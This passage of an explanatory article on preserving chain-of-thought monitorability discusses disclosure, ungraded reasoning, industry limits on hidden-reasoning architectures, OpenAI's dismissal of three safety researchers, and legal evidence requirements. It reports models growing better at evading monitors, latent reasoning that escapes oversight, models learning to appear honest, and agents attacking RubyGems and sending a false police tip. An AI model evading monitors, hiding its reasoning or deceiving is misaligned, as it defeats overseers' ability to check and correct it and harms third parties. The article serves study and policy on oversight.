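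Access for outsiders matters because most current figures come from private tests that nobody else can repeat. But that access would have to be limited. The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend that companies publish internal reasoning, because companies that did might feel pressure to tidy it up for the public.

Publication wouldn't force any company to change its plans. OpenAI's report of Astra's decline drew a lot of criticism, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputation alone may not protect monitorability. Voluntary reporting can even put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that measures and admits a decline gets worse headlines than one that never checks. A reporting requirement for all companies would reduce that problem.

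### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Companies can also stop their training systems from grading the chain of thought. *Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. For example, if a developer trains a model until its answers look honest, reasoning that the developer never graded can help show whether the model became honest or just learned to appear so.

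This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, since it mostly requires companies to do what several already say they do. Redwood's suggested test for accidental grading would catch errors like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the spillover from training on answers.

There can be good reasons to grade reasoning, though. The Frontier Model Forum mentions *process supervision*, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good answers, and says this might be worth some loss of monitorability.

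Leaving reasoning ungraded during training helps much less when the reasoning is latent. It can keep written reasoning from being shaped to suit the grader, but it can't make a model write out reasoning that it can do without text. In Coconut, the training algorithm directly adjusts every hidden thought to make the answer more accurate. A developer could still avoid training the model against the probes used to read those thoughts, but would have no ungraded text to examine instead.

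### A shared limit

Disclosure and better training both leave each company free to choose a less readable design. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem. If hidden reasoning made a model 30% cheaper to run, every company might still prefer that nobody used it, but the only company to refuse it would have to charge more than its rivals or earn less.

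The solution depends on the size of the saving, which is part of what Delaney and colleagues call the monitorability tax. If the saving is small, a voluntary agreement might be enough. If it is large, companies would be tempted to break the agreement, and governments might have to enforce it. Domestic rules would then put local companies at a disadvantage unless other countries adopted them too.

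The industry already has a weak version of such an agreement. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended preferring architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until other ways of understanding models provide similar insight. When the news about Astra broke, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But the Forum's recommendation applies only "all else equal", and the Forum says that other considerations may override it. A company could cite that exception to justify looping if it thought the benefits outweighed the loss of readable reasoning.

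Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on a firmer standard, and said it would need both careful technical specifications and political will. One difficulty is deciding what the standard should limit. A cap on hidden depth is fairly easy to check, but DiffusionGemma might exceed it and still be about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model. A company could also stay under the cap even if its model's chain of thought were full of "ear illusions".

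A minimum monitorability score would be closer to what overseers care about. But scores depend on the tests and the monitor, and they can fall because a model has stopped misbehaving. One contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese and/or training against CoTs?* expects a required score to lead to gaming and unproductive fighting. They are also interested in having companies disclose how monitorable their internally used models are, and ask whether a commitment could cover both architecture and monitorability. A limit on architecture would relieve some of the pressure on the text and give interpretability researchers more time.

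Combining the depth limit with tests of the finished model seems the most promising option, because the limit could apply before training and the tests could catch problems it missed. Companies would still have to agree on two numbers instead of one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Several companies were discussing commitments of this kind when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Mikita Balesni had been coordinating the discussions for OpenAI. Tomek Korbak had been investigating why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

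OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Understanding AI reports that Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and that Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni says this implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

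Wang says the only reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they told The Information about Astra's architecture and say the article undermined their work on limits between companies. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to let its researchers discuss safety openly with people outside the company. They also argue that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with anything that makes their leading models harder to monitor.

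On 9 October, OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself.

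Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, but a company that had punished someone for criticism would also have reasons to keep quiet. The three researchers can describe only what OpenAI told them and what they remember doing.

The uncertainty could affect the negotiations. A researcher who helps write a standard for several companies has to tell people at the others something about how her own company's models work. If she doesn't know how much she may say, she will probably say less. The letter asks OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whoever takes over from Balesni, regardless of why he had to leave.

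OpenAI has also yet to give anything up because of its agreement with the letter. According to a staff memo, the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, but it later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests.

### What the law could require

The lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal website Lawfare in November, that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with incidents from that year, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a real police department. They worry that AI nobody can monitor will undermine accountability.

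Written reasoning can help explain why an agent sent the false tip. The agent might have believed the tip, or it might have invented it to complete a task. The police would receive the same message either way, but the company would need a different fix in each case, and a court might want to know whether the company had seen earlier signs of dishonesty. These questions would be much harder to answer if the agent's reasoning was never in text.

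A law could restrict architectures directly, but legislators would have the same problem of deciding what to limit, and they can't revise a definition as quickly as engineers can design around it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments first build the means to verify compliance, which would be useful whichever rule they chose.

A rule requiring developers to keep evidence would be easier to write. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that US state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. For a model that reasons in text, the rule could cover the full chain of thought and the record of the model's actions.

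A company using a looped model wouldn't have to store every hidden state. If it had kept the model version, the text, the number of loops and the random starting numbers, it could recompute the states by running the model again. An agent with vector memories would be harder to reconstruct, because the company would also need each memory as it was at the time of the incident. Investigators would then have an exact numerical record, but the tools for interpreting it can get details wrong, such as which city a hospital is in.
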